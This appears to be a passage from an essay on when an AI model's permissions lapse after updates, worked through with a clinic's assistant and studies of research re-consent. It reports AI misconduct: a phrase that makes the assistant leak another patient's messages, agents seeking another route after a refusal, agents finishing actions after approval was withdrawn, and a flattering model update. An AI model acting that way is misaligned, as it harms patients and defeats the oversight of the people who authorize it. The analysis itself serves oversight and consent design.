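The clinic has 3,000 letters its staff wrote to 1,200 patients, and the vendor offers to fine-tune the model on them. A trial version, fine-tuned on letters the vendor made up, misses 2 of 200 urgent messages, compared with 4 for the January system.

Despite this result, the change fails the notice criterion. Fine-tuning is not on the manager's list, so she has to approve it first. On the patients' form, 700 people accepted fine-tuning and 300 refused it. The other 200 left before the clinic introduced the form. The clinic may use only the letters to the 700 who accepted. Wong and Hsu similarly require researchers to get new consent before retraining a model on participants' data if the original form didn't mention retraining.

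The letters may also describe people who never signed anything, such as a husband whose drinking worries his wife. Including these people would change who the system affects, so the clinic should remove those passages or leave the letters out. It has to do all this before training starts, since it can't easily remove a letter from a trained model. After training, it should repeat the full test.

### Six months of memory

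By July, the assistant has stored 900 notes. Its weights, instructions and tools still match the January records exactly. The clinic tests it twice on the same 200 urgent messages, using real patients' accounts. The assistant sends 196 of the messages to a nurse when its memory is empty but only 188 with the July memory, so it fails the behavior criterion.

The notes explain most of the difference. Of the 900 notes, 870 are about contact preferences, which the manager permitted. The other 30 describe patients as "anxious" or as people who "write about everything", and 9 of the 12 missed messages came from those patients' accounts. Chen and colleagues treat this kind of harm separately from drift caused by updates, because accumulated context can cause it even if the model stays the same.

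The 30 notes also fail the notice criterion, since the manager allowed notes only about contact preferences. A nurse should answer those patients while staff delete the notes and anything the assistant has built from them. If the assistant then sends at least 192 of the urgent messages to a nurse, the manager's authorization continues without a new decision. The outside reviewer should consider whether the patients' agreement covered notes about their character. It probably didn't, because a patient who lets software read her messages to answer them wouldn't expect it to keep a judgment of her that affects later replies. The clinic should also check whether the assistant missed any real urgent messages from those 30 patients.

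### A tool that sends money abroad

In August, the vendor gives all its customers a tool for international payments. The tool can send up to $5,000 to any account and bypasses the clinic's gateway. The assistant hasn't used it.

The change fails the ceiling criterion on the day the tool arrives, because that criterion concerns what the system can do. It also fails the safeguards criterion, because the gateway can't stop a payment that never passes through it. The manager also had no notice of such a tool. The clinic should switch the tool off the same day, after which the old authorization covers the assistant again. If the vendor provides no switch, the clinic should disconnect the assistant from its bank account. Telling the assistant not to use the tool wouldn't be enough, since a malicious invoice might get it to do so anyway.

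If the manager wants the tool because one supplier is in Canada, she needs to make a new authorization with its own limit, perhaps $150 a month to that supplier, with her signature on each transfer. Six months of correct domestic payments don't replace that authorization. She doesn't need to ask patients, because they never authorized the clinic's payments.

### A flaw in an unchanged system

In September, a researcher finds a phrase that can make the assistant include another patient's words in its reply. The clinic tries the phrase 20 times, and it works 9 times. The assistant has not changed, and it still passes all the January tests, which did not include the phrase.

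Only the new facts criterion fails, but that is enough to suspend replies immediately. Many patients would have refused if they had known that a stranger could read their messages. Invoice payments can continue if the flaw doesn't affect them. The suspension must also cover replies the assistant has already written but not sent. Shajari describes the same problem with a trading order that waits in a queue while the agent's limit falls. If the software doesn't check the agent's authority again just before the trade, it will carry out an order that is no longer allowed.

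If the vendor repairs the flaw in three days and the clinic's records show that nobody exploited it, the clinic should tell patients and remind them that they can leave, but the reviewer may reasonably conclude that it needn't collect new signatures. If the records show that 14 patients' messages reached other people, the clinic should tell those 14 what happened and ask every patient for consent again before the assistant resumes. The risk was greater than the form had led patients to believe, and repairing one flaw doesn't show that there are no others like it.

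### Would the criteria stop every release?

These criteria would stop some changes, but most routine ones could go ahead. Suppose the clinic's assistant undergoes 40 changes in a year, consisting of 24 reworded instructions, 10 security patches, 4 new models, a new tool and a fine-tuning. The manager would have to make a new decision about only the tool and the fine-tuning, and patients would have to decide about only the fine-tuning. The manager's list already covers the other 38. The instructions and patches would need a record and a quick test, while each new model would need the full test and her signature before it could make payments. Zhang and Zhang likewise say that their approach doesn't require a new request after every update.

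Wong and Hsu respond to the same worry about children's trials by reserving the closest oversight for the riskiest trials and defining precise triggers for review. They propose a rapid review if accuracy differs by more than 5% between groups, or if a measure such as sensitivity falls by more than 10% from the baseline. They have not tested whether these thresholds protect participants. A threshold has to reflect the harm that an error can do. The 10% threshold is too loose for the clinic, because an assistant that caught 196 of 200 urgent messages in January could fall to about 176 before a review was required.

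The objection is strongest where tests are expensive. A small clinic can't collect the thousands of messages needed to show that a new model is no worse for any group of patients. The vendor could pay an outside evaluator to run one large test for all its customers, and each clinic could then add a small test of its own. A clinic without access to a shared test should give the assistant less to do, for example by having a nurse approve its replies.

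Nobody knows how often the criteria would interrupt a harmless change. Chen and colleagues report that no benchmark yet measures how many valid authorizations a rule would cancel, or how many invalid ones it would keep, for agents in real use.

### Who judges the change, and who can understand the evidence?

Vendors would still make many of the initial judgments, since they know what they have changed, but the clinic can check several of the criteria itself. It can test the gateway, list the assistant's tools and run its own private messages. It depends most on the vendor for new facts, because the vendor usually hears of flaws first. The contract should therefore require the vendor to report serious flaws within a fixed time, including those that other customers find. Bromwich and Millum's account supports placing this duty on the vendor, which has information that the manager needs and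 can't get herself.

The manager and the patients may not understand the evidence they receive, which matters if consent requires understanding. *Contentment is not consent* describes Dougherty's view that valid consent requires a person to understand the relevant risks, benefits and alternatives. If a patient and a medic share no language, valid consent is impossible, and the medic has to openly justify treatment by the patient's interests. In *Waiver or Understanding*, a recorded University of Oxford seminar, the philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan argues that people can give valid informed consent without understanding the standard disclosure.

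The manager and the nurses set the margins, and a reviewer checks the tests. Patients don't have to interpret a confidence interval, because they learn the result in ordinary words, such as "the new assistant missed 12 of 200 urgent messages in Spanish; the old one missed 4." Spanish-speaking patients have to be told this in Spanish. If the clinic can't explain a change this simply, it shouldn't rely on patients' consent to it. Patients can refuse without understanding the change, because refusing leaves their rights as they were.

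### Is an accountable company enough?

If the manager was relying on the vendor in January, the version of the model the vendor runs may seem unimportant. The criteria partly reflect this view, because her list permits new models from the same vendor but not from another vendor.

When only small sums of money are at risk, a promise of compensation can replace much of the testing. If the vendor agrees to refund any wrong payment within a week, the manager can reasonably accept updates to the payment software with little evidence. But a refund doesn't help a patient whose heart attack the assistant overlooked, and compensation is a poor remedy for a leaked message about a pregnancy, since nobody can make the recipient forget it.

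The comparison with a cleaning firm, whose customers accept whichever cleaner arrives, also has a limit. A careless cleaner affects only the buildings she cleans, but a vendor that releases a faulty model can affect every clinic it serves on the same day, before any of them has time to complain.

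## Asking again, and what the system may do meanwhile

If the September flaw had exposed patients' messages, the clinic would have had to ask roughly 1,000 people for consent again. Some would have answered the same day and others never. The clinic would have had to decide what to tell them, what to do about those who didn't reply, and what the assistant could do in the meantime. Medical researchers have faced the same decisions when they went back to people who had joined a study years earlier, and several have published the results.

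### Whom to ask

Grantors can decide only about what was theirs to give. Suppose the clinic wants the assistant to read laboratory results and explain them to patients. The manager has to agree, because this goes beyond her effect ceiling, and each patient has to agree to the use of their own results. A regulator may also have to approve it if the explanations affect treatment. The clinic should ask the manager first, because if she refuses, it won't need to write to the 1,000 patients. But she can't agree on the patients' behalf, and if 900 of them agree, the assistant still may not use the results of the 100 who don't.

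*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes how software can combine approvals wrongly, which could easily happen at the clinic. Suppose the manager approves an invoice for $150. The supplier corrects it to $180, and she approves the new version but then withdraws that approval. The first approval is still live because she forgot about it. A program that checks separately for a live approval and for an approval of the current version would find both and pay $180, although no live approval covers that payment. The paper's remedy is to require one complete approval that covers the exact action and the current facts.

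The clinic's records should therefore show who agreed, to which version of the request, and when. If patients agree to the laboratory plan because a nurse will check each explanation, and the manager later approves a version without the nurse, the two approvals together don't authorize either version.

Some people can't answer for themselves. In the British Cognitive Function and Ageing Study, researchers accepted agreement given on a participant's behalf. A clinic will also have patients who could decide in January but no longer can, and it has to send the request to whoever can legally decide for them.

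Others can't be found. *Research Practice and Participant Preferences* (Trinidad, Fullerton and colleagues, 2011) recommends that researchers who can't reach people at least explain and justify their plans in public, for example in local media, and invite comments. This makes the researchers answerable to the public, but it doesn't get anyone's consent. It would be simpler for the clinic to leave out the records of anyone it can't reach.

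### What a useful request says

The largest published exercise was in Norway. HUNT 2, a health survey of one county, collected blood between 1995 and 1997. Holmen, Kjelsaas and colleagues (2004), in *Befolkningens holdninger til genetisk epidemiologi illustrert ved spørsmål om fornyet samtykke*, explain that about 33,000 participants had signed a form promising to ask them before any research on their blood. The data protection authority had insisted on that promise, then dropped it after the researchers complained, so later participants signed a broader form. In April 2002, the researchers wrote to all 61,426 people because they wanted to do genetic studies, which the original invitation hadn't mentioned.

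The letter had both versions of the consent form on the back so people could compare the terms. The letter and an enclosed brochure explained that researchers could now use the blood in genetic studies without knowing whose it was. They also explained that nobody would get individual results. Anyone who objected could return a slip in a prepaid envelope, or phone, fax or email. The biobank would then remove the sample and delete the data.

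Some people still returned the slip because they thought they had to in order to stay in. The researchers noticed and sent a confirmation to everyone who had withdrawn, and 45 people replied that they had meant to stay in. A confirmation is easy to send, and the clinic should send one too. But it catches only one kind of mistake, because someone who wanted to leave and wrongly thought she needn't do anything got no second letter.

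For the laboratory results, the clinic could write something like this, with invented figures:

> We would like our AI assistant to start reading your laboratory results and answering your questions about them on November 1. It now reads only your messages. In a test on 300 made-up results, it explained 6 wrongly. A nurse will check every reply about an abnormal result. You can say no and keep using the assistant for everything else. If we don't hear from you by October 20, it will not read your results. You can change your answer at any time by calling the front desk.

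The letter tells the patient what would change, what the clinic measured, what she can refuse and what happens if she ignores it. A sentence such as "we are upgrading your experience" would leave out all of this information.

Requests to the manager need the same care. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of AI agents damaging users' files, found that approval prompts show a command but not its effect on the files. Running "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but a user who approves it authorizes whatever code the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that prompts should also show whether an action can be undone. The manager would learn little from "Approve model update?", but she could decide sensibly if the request gave the number of urgent messages each version missed and the last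 date she could go back to the old one.

### What silence means

Requests also differ in what happens to people who don't reply.

| Method | Effect of not replying | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | The change doesn't apply to that person | The assistant starts reading laboratory results |
| Opt-out | The change applies | The assistant starts sending reminders of booked appointments, which the reviewer thinks the form covers but some patients may dislike |
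| Notice alone | The change applies, and the only way to refuse it is to leave | The vendor installs a new model of the kind the form described |

Under opt-in, the clinic loses patients who would have agreed but didn't read the letter, while under opt-out, patients who didn't read it and would have refused become part of something they never heard about. So opt-in is the right method whenever a change goes beyond what people agreed to. Opt-out is easier to defend when people have already given active consent that arguably covers the change. Holmen and colleagues persuaded their ethics committee with that argument. They expected many people to think they had already agreed and throw a second form away.

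Software companies use all these methods, sometimes for a single change. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users before it ran a command or edited a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on individual and team plans switched in August to a mode in which an automated check reviews each action. Users who had never chosen a setting got a notice, and the new mode started automatically. Users who had chosen a different setting might get a prompt asking whether to switch. The mode stayed opt-in for large business customers, though Anthropic planned to change that default within about a month.

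Users could turn the mode off, so for those who had never chosen a setting, the change was opt-out. But it let the agent do more without asking them, and some of them probably never read the notice. Anthropic presented evidence that the automated check is safer than users' own review. That evidence is relevant to whether the change was a good idea, but a user could accept it and still want to be asked.

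### What happened when researchers asked again

Wallace and colleagues collected results from five studies that recontacted their participants. In a sixth, *Re-contacting participants for inclusion in the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP)*, Cote, Harrison and colleagues (2014) wrote to people in and around Detroit after as long as ten years without contact.

| Study | What the researchers asked for | Did silence count as yes? | Result |
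|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Function and Ageing Study, UK | Agreement to uses that the original form had not explained well | No | 197 of 224 agreed (88%) |
| Prostate cancer project, UK, one site | Research on any disease, not only cancer | No | 269 of 313 agreed (86%); 44 declined |
| eMERGE, US | Placing data in a federal genetic database | No | 1,159 of 1,340 agreed (86%); 152 refused; 29 were ineligible |
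| MONICA, Sweden | Genetic research on stored blood | No | Of 1,409 people, 93% agreed to academic research and 91% to industrial research |
| HUNT 2, Norway | Genetic research on stored blood | Yes | 1,185 of 61,426 withdrew (1.9%) |
| Lung cancer studies, Detroit | Placing data in a federal genetic database | No | 775 of 1,833 agreed in writing (42%) |

Holmen and colleagues give the Norwegian figure as 1,187, a difference too small to matter.

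Norway's 98% counts everyone who didn't refuse as agreeing, so the rates don't show that Norwegians were the most willing and people in Detroit the least. In Detroit, only 98 people refused. The researchers couldn't locate another 678, 252 said on the phone that they would return the form and never did, and 30 were too ill. Counted as in Norway, the same responses would have produced a rate of 95%. Of those who gave a clear answer, about 89% said yes. The researchers could truthfully have reported either of these percentages for Detroit instead of the one they chose.

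Stegmayr and Asplund (2002) report in *Informed consent for genetic research on blood stored for more than a decade* that 31 people, or 2.2%, refused in the Swedish study, which is close to the Norwegian rate. Sweden's agreement rate is lower mainly because 67 people sent no answer or an incomplete one.

de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues (2023), in *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures*, reviewed 15 studies of consent to research on health records. The average agreement rate was 84% with opt-in and 96.8% in the one study that used only opt-out. A comparison within a single study is more informative, because the people and the question are alike. One Australian study tried both methods on parents, asking to link their children's vaccination and hospital records. With opt-in, 21% agreed, and with opt-out, 95.6% did. Most of that gap must come from parents who did nothing, so an opt-out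 rate of 96% says very little about how many people want the change.

In the studies de Man and colleagues reviewed, people who opted in were also more often male, better educated and richer than the rest. This difference can distort research, and researchers cite it as a reason to prefer opt-out. The argument is weak for the laboratory results, because the clinic isn't using them to draw conclusions about a population. It is stronger for fine-tuning, because a model trained only on letters to patients who opt in may learn least about the patients who already find the clinic hardest to use.

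Asking again also loses some participants and costs money. Wallace and colleagues report that MONICA lost 13% of its members. Stegmayr and Asplund's own figures put the loss at about 12%, or 183 of the 1,494 people who had given blood. Of those 183 people, 85 had died, moved abroad or had no known address before the letters went out, so the request accounts for only about half of the loss. The Detroit researchers spent roughly $48 for each person they tried to reach and made more than eight phone calls for every consent. The clinic would pay far less, because its patients already write to it.

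### Why people want to be asked

Most people say yes when asked again, but they may still object to not being asked. Trinidad and colleagues surveyed 365 eMERGE participants who had agreed, and 90% thought it important that the researchers had asked. An opt-out would have been unacceptable to 40%. Being told afterwards would have been unacceptable to 67%, nearly as many as the 70% who objected to sharing the data with neither notice nor permission.

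These people had all agreed to the new use, so they were not objecting to the research. Trinidad and colleagues found that participants saw the request as a sign of the researchers' respect. They also quote a plaintiff who sued Texas over research on newborns' blood samples, and who might not have sued if the state had sent her a letter asking first: "if you had asked me, I probably would have consented."

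The survey left out everyone who refused or never answered, and its participants were mostly older, white and fairly well educated. Nobody has asked the same questions about updates to an AI assistant, which happen far more often. In MONICA, only 22% of those who agreed wanted researchers to ask them again before every new project.

### When people stop reading the question

Consent fatigue is the tendency to resent frequent requests or agree to them without thinking. Researchers often raise it as a reason not to ask, but Wallace and colleagues cite a survey of cancer patients with mixed results. 58% called a second request a waste of time and money, while 51.7% would have felt respected and involved, so some patients must have held both views.

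The evidence about AI agents is less ambiguous, perhaps because users face dozens or hundreds of requests a day, while a biobank donor faces one in a decade. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code users approved 97% of requests for single actions. They may often have been right, since most of those actions are safe. But the same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests they read a request more carefully when it describes something they care about.

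Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had nothing of their own to lose because they were working on someone else's project, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. Even so, the fall from 17% to 5% is hard to explain without fatigue.

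*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 of the 290 reports it studied. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. Some reports had both problems. The study included only cases that went wrong, so it can't show how often user review prevented harm.

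A long record of approvals is therefore poor evidence that the manager trusts the assistant, and the clinic shouldn't use it to justify raising a limit. *Let the Agent Do It?* makes the same point about programmers, who may approve actions out of habit or to keep work moving. The clinic can reduce the problem by asking her less often. She could approve whole kinds of action at once and get individual requests only for payments she can't recover. The clinic could also copy Anthropic's experiment by having a colleague add, once a month, a fake invoice that she ought to refuse. If she approves it, the clinic knows that her approvals no longer protect it, and it can rearrange the work before it receives a real invoice that she should refuse.

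### Narrowing and widening

The clinic may narrow what the assistant does without asking anyone, so it can avoid many requests. Doing less than a patient allowed leaves part of her permission unused and takes nothing from her. The manager can cut the payment limit from $200 to $50. If she later restores it to $200, she is still within the ceiling and needs only the evidence she specified in January. Shajari similarly argues that evidence can restore authority up to the ceiling, but that raising the ceiling takes an explicit decision, made by the person who set it or through another authorized process.

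Swapping one power for another counts as widening. If the assistant stops paying suppliers and starts issuing refunds to patients, the manager has to agree, however small the refunds are.

Narrowing the assistant's role can also give someone else a larger one. If a nurse at the clinic takes over the messages in Spanish, patients lose nothing, since they already expect the staff to read what they write. But patients have to agree before the clinic sends those messages to an outside translation company, because strangers will then read them.

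Narrowing what a system does may still call for notice. A patient who works nights may depend on using an assistant at 3 a.m. to book appointments. She has no right to the assistant, but she needs to know that it has stopped taking bookings before she relies on it again.

### What the system may do before the answer comes

While it waits, the clinic can keep the old version running, reduce the assistant's authority or suspend it.

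| Measure | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old version | It still works, and nobody has found a serious fault in it | The vendor may retire it or stop fixing its security holes |
| Reduce authority | The doubt concerns particular tasks or patients | Staff have to do the rest of the work |
| Suspend | Serious harm could happen before the answer arrives | Patients wait longer for replies |

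For the laboratory results, the clinic leaves the assistant as it is until November. If the vendor replaces the model before the manager has decided about payments, the new model can draft them for her to send. A leak of messages calls for suspension. The clinic should set an end date for whichever measure it chooses. Otherwise a temporary arrangement can run for a year without anyone asking for authorization again.

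*Let the Agent Do It?* points out that coding agents are designed to look for another route when a user denies a request. If the manager refuses a bank transfer, the assistant might likewise try to pay the same supplier by card. When she refuses, she should therefore name the result she doesn't want, and the gateway should block every way of reaching it.

### Orders approved under an earlier limit

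A reduction in authority has to reach work that is already under way. Shajari's framework does this by numbering the agent's authority states. The number, which he calls an epoch, goes up by one whenever the agent's authority changes, in either direction:

*N*(new) = *N*(old) + 1 if the agent's authority has changed; otherwise *N*(new) = *N*(old)

Every approved action carries the number of the state under which the system approved it. In Shajari's example, a trading agent gets approval for an order under state 41, and the order waits in a queue. Before a program submits it, new market evidence leads the system to cut the agent's trading limit, which starts state 42. A program that checked only whether the order had approval would send it. Shajari's enforcement point compares 41 with 42 and rejects the order, which then needs a complete new check under state 42.

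Suppose the order was for $8,000 and the limit fell from $10,000 to $5,000. The order would fail the new check. If the limit had fallen only to $9,000, the order would still be out of date, but it would pass the new check and go ahead. The number shows only that the system has to decide again, not whether the action is acceptable.

After the new check, the system can approve the order, refuse it, hold it until some condition is met, or escalate it to a person. The agent may not proceed with an order that has been held or escalated. At the clinic, if the manager approved a $150 payment on Friday for Monday and then cut the limit to $50 over the weekend, the payment would go on hold.

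Suppose the $8,000 order also needed clearance from a compliance officer, who then withdraws that clearance. The agent's general limit is still $10,000, so its authority hasn't changed and the number stays at 41, even though the order is no longer cleared. Shajari proposes a second number for approvals of this kind, but his prototype doesn't include it. The prototype did reject out-of-date orders before they reached a simulated broker. With a real broker, protection also depends on where the check takes place. If the program checks the number and then sends the order, the limit could fall in between, so the check and the trade have to happen as a single step.

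### Whether agents stop by themselves

Such machinery would matter less if agents reliably noticed that they had lost permission. In July 2026, Santos-Grueiro tested whether they do, using five models: Qwen, Gemma, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Fable and Sonnet. Each model did 18 office and software tasks under instructions that allowed a change only while the approval for it, and the conditions behind that approval, still held. Partway through, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or changed one of the facts it depended on. The model then got no signal, a plain notice, or an optional tool for checking the current status.

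The table gives the number of runs in which the agent finished the task with an action it was no longer allowed to take.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Fable | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Sonnet | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider declined to answer some of the requests.

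In many of the runs without a signal, the agent had no way to learn of the change, so those results look worse than they are. But its ordinary tools could have revealed 14 of the changes, and most models still went ahead in more than half of those cases. The status tool helped more the more often a model checked it. GPT checked after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and its unauthorized changes fell from 25 to 2. Sonnet checked in only 12 runs, and its unauthorized changes fell from 30 to 22. Qwen never checked and did no better than without the tool.

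Notifying the agent worked much better, though not for every model. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice, it had sent the final action together with the preparation, before any notice could arrive, so no change to the notice's wording would have prevented those 12 failures.

A check at the point of action stopped all the unauthorized changes, as it was built to do. In a separate test on programming tasks, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published code in all 12 runs where permission to publish had lapsed and there was no check. With a check in place, they never published the code, and in 11 of 12 runs they moved it to a test site instead, which their instructions allowed.

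The clinic should enforce the new limit at the gateway and also tell the assistant about it, so that the assistant can find useful work within it. The manager also shouldn't assume that an agent will stop when approval is withdrawn just because it scores high on a standard test. Santos-Grueiro added withdrawn approvals to three tasks from a well-known customer service benchmark, and the official scoring gave full credit for the unauthorized changes because it checked only whether the agent had updated the database correctly.

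### Refusing when the old version is going away

The option to refuse a new model is worth less to users when the old one is about to be removed. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Many users protested, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. In February 2026, it permanently retired the model from ChatGPT after about two weeks' notice.

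The protest got those customers six more months with the old model, but only because OpenAI chose to listen. They had no right to it, and people who used ChatGPT for free didn't get it back. By February, a customer who disliked the newer models could only accept them or leave. A company that offers only that choice is giving notice, and it shouldn't describe the customer's continued use as consent.

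A company may still retire an old model, which costs money to run and may have faults of its own. OpenAI had to withdraw a flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025, for example. But the right to retire a model doesn't give its replacement the old model's permissions. Suppose a customer had let an assistant running on GPT-4o send emails in her name. She can't stop the retirement, but she can decline to let the new model send anything until she has tried it. The company can make this possible by limiting the replacement to reading and drafting at first, and asking her before it sends its first email.

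Before the vendor announces a retirement date for the old model, the clinic's manager should settle how long the old and new models will overlap, perhaps 60 days. If she refuses the new model, she also needs a copy of the assistant's records in a format another vendor can use. Patients who refuse the new model need the staffed phone line.

### Changing the terms quietly

A company might try to avoid the question by rewriting the agreement to cover the change. In a post to AI companies, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, warns that this may be unfair or deceptive. For example, a company might start sharing customers' data or training AI on it, and disclose this only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms of service or privacy policy.

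The agency has brought cases on this basis for about two decades. It alleged that Gateway Learning, the maker of the "Hooked on Phonics" reading program, broke the law by changing its privacy policy so it could share customers' data, without notifying them or getting their consent. More recently, it made a similar allegation against a genetic-testing company that had expanded the kinds of outside companies that could receive data it had already collected.

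Both cases concern promises about personal data, and they don't establish that a vendor must ask before it replaces a model. The FTC warns only that a quiet change "may be" unlawful, so each change is open to argument. But the cases do bear directly on fine-tuning. If the clinic's form promised in January that the assistant would read messages only to answer them, the clinic can't add a line about training in June and apply it to messages it already has. It could offer new terms for later messages if it tells patients plainly, but it needs each patient's agreement to train on the older ones.

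The FTC adds that people may find it hard to switch services once a company has attracted them with good terms. Switching clinics is harder than switching most websites. The manager should keep every version of the form with its dates, as the Norwegian researchers did, so that she can look up what the clinic had promised a patient when it received a particular message.
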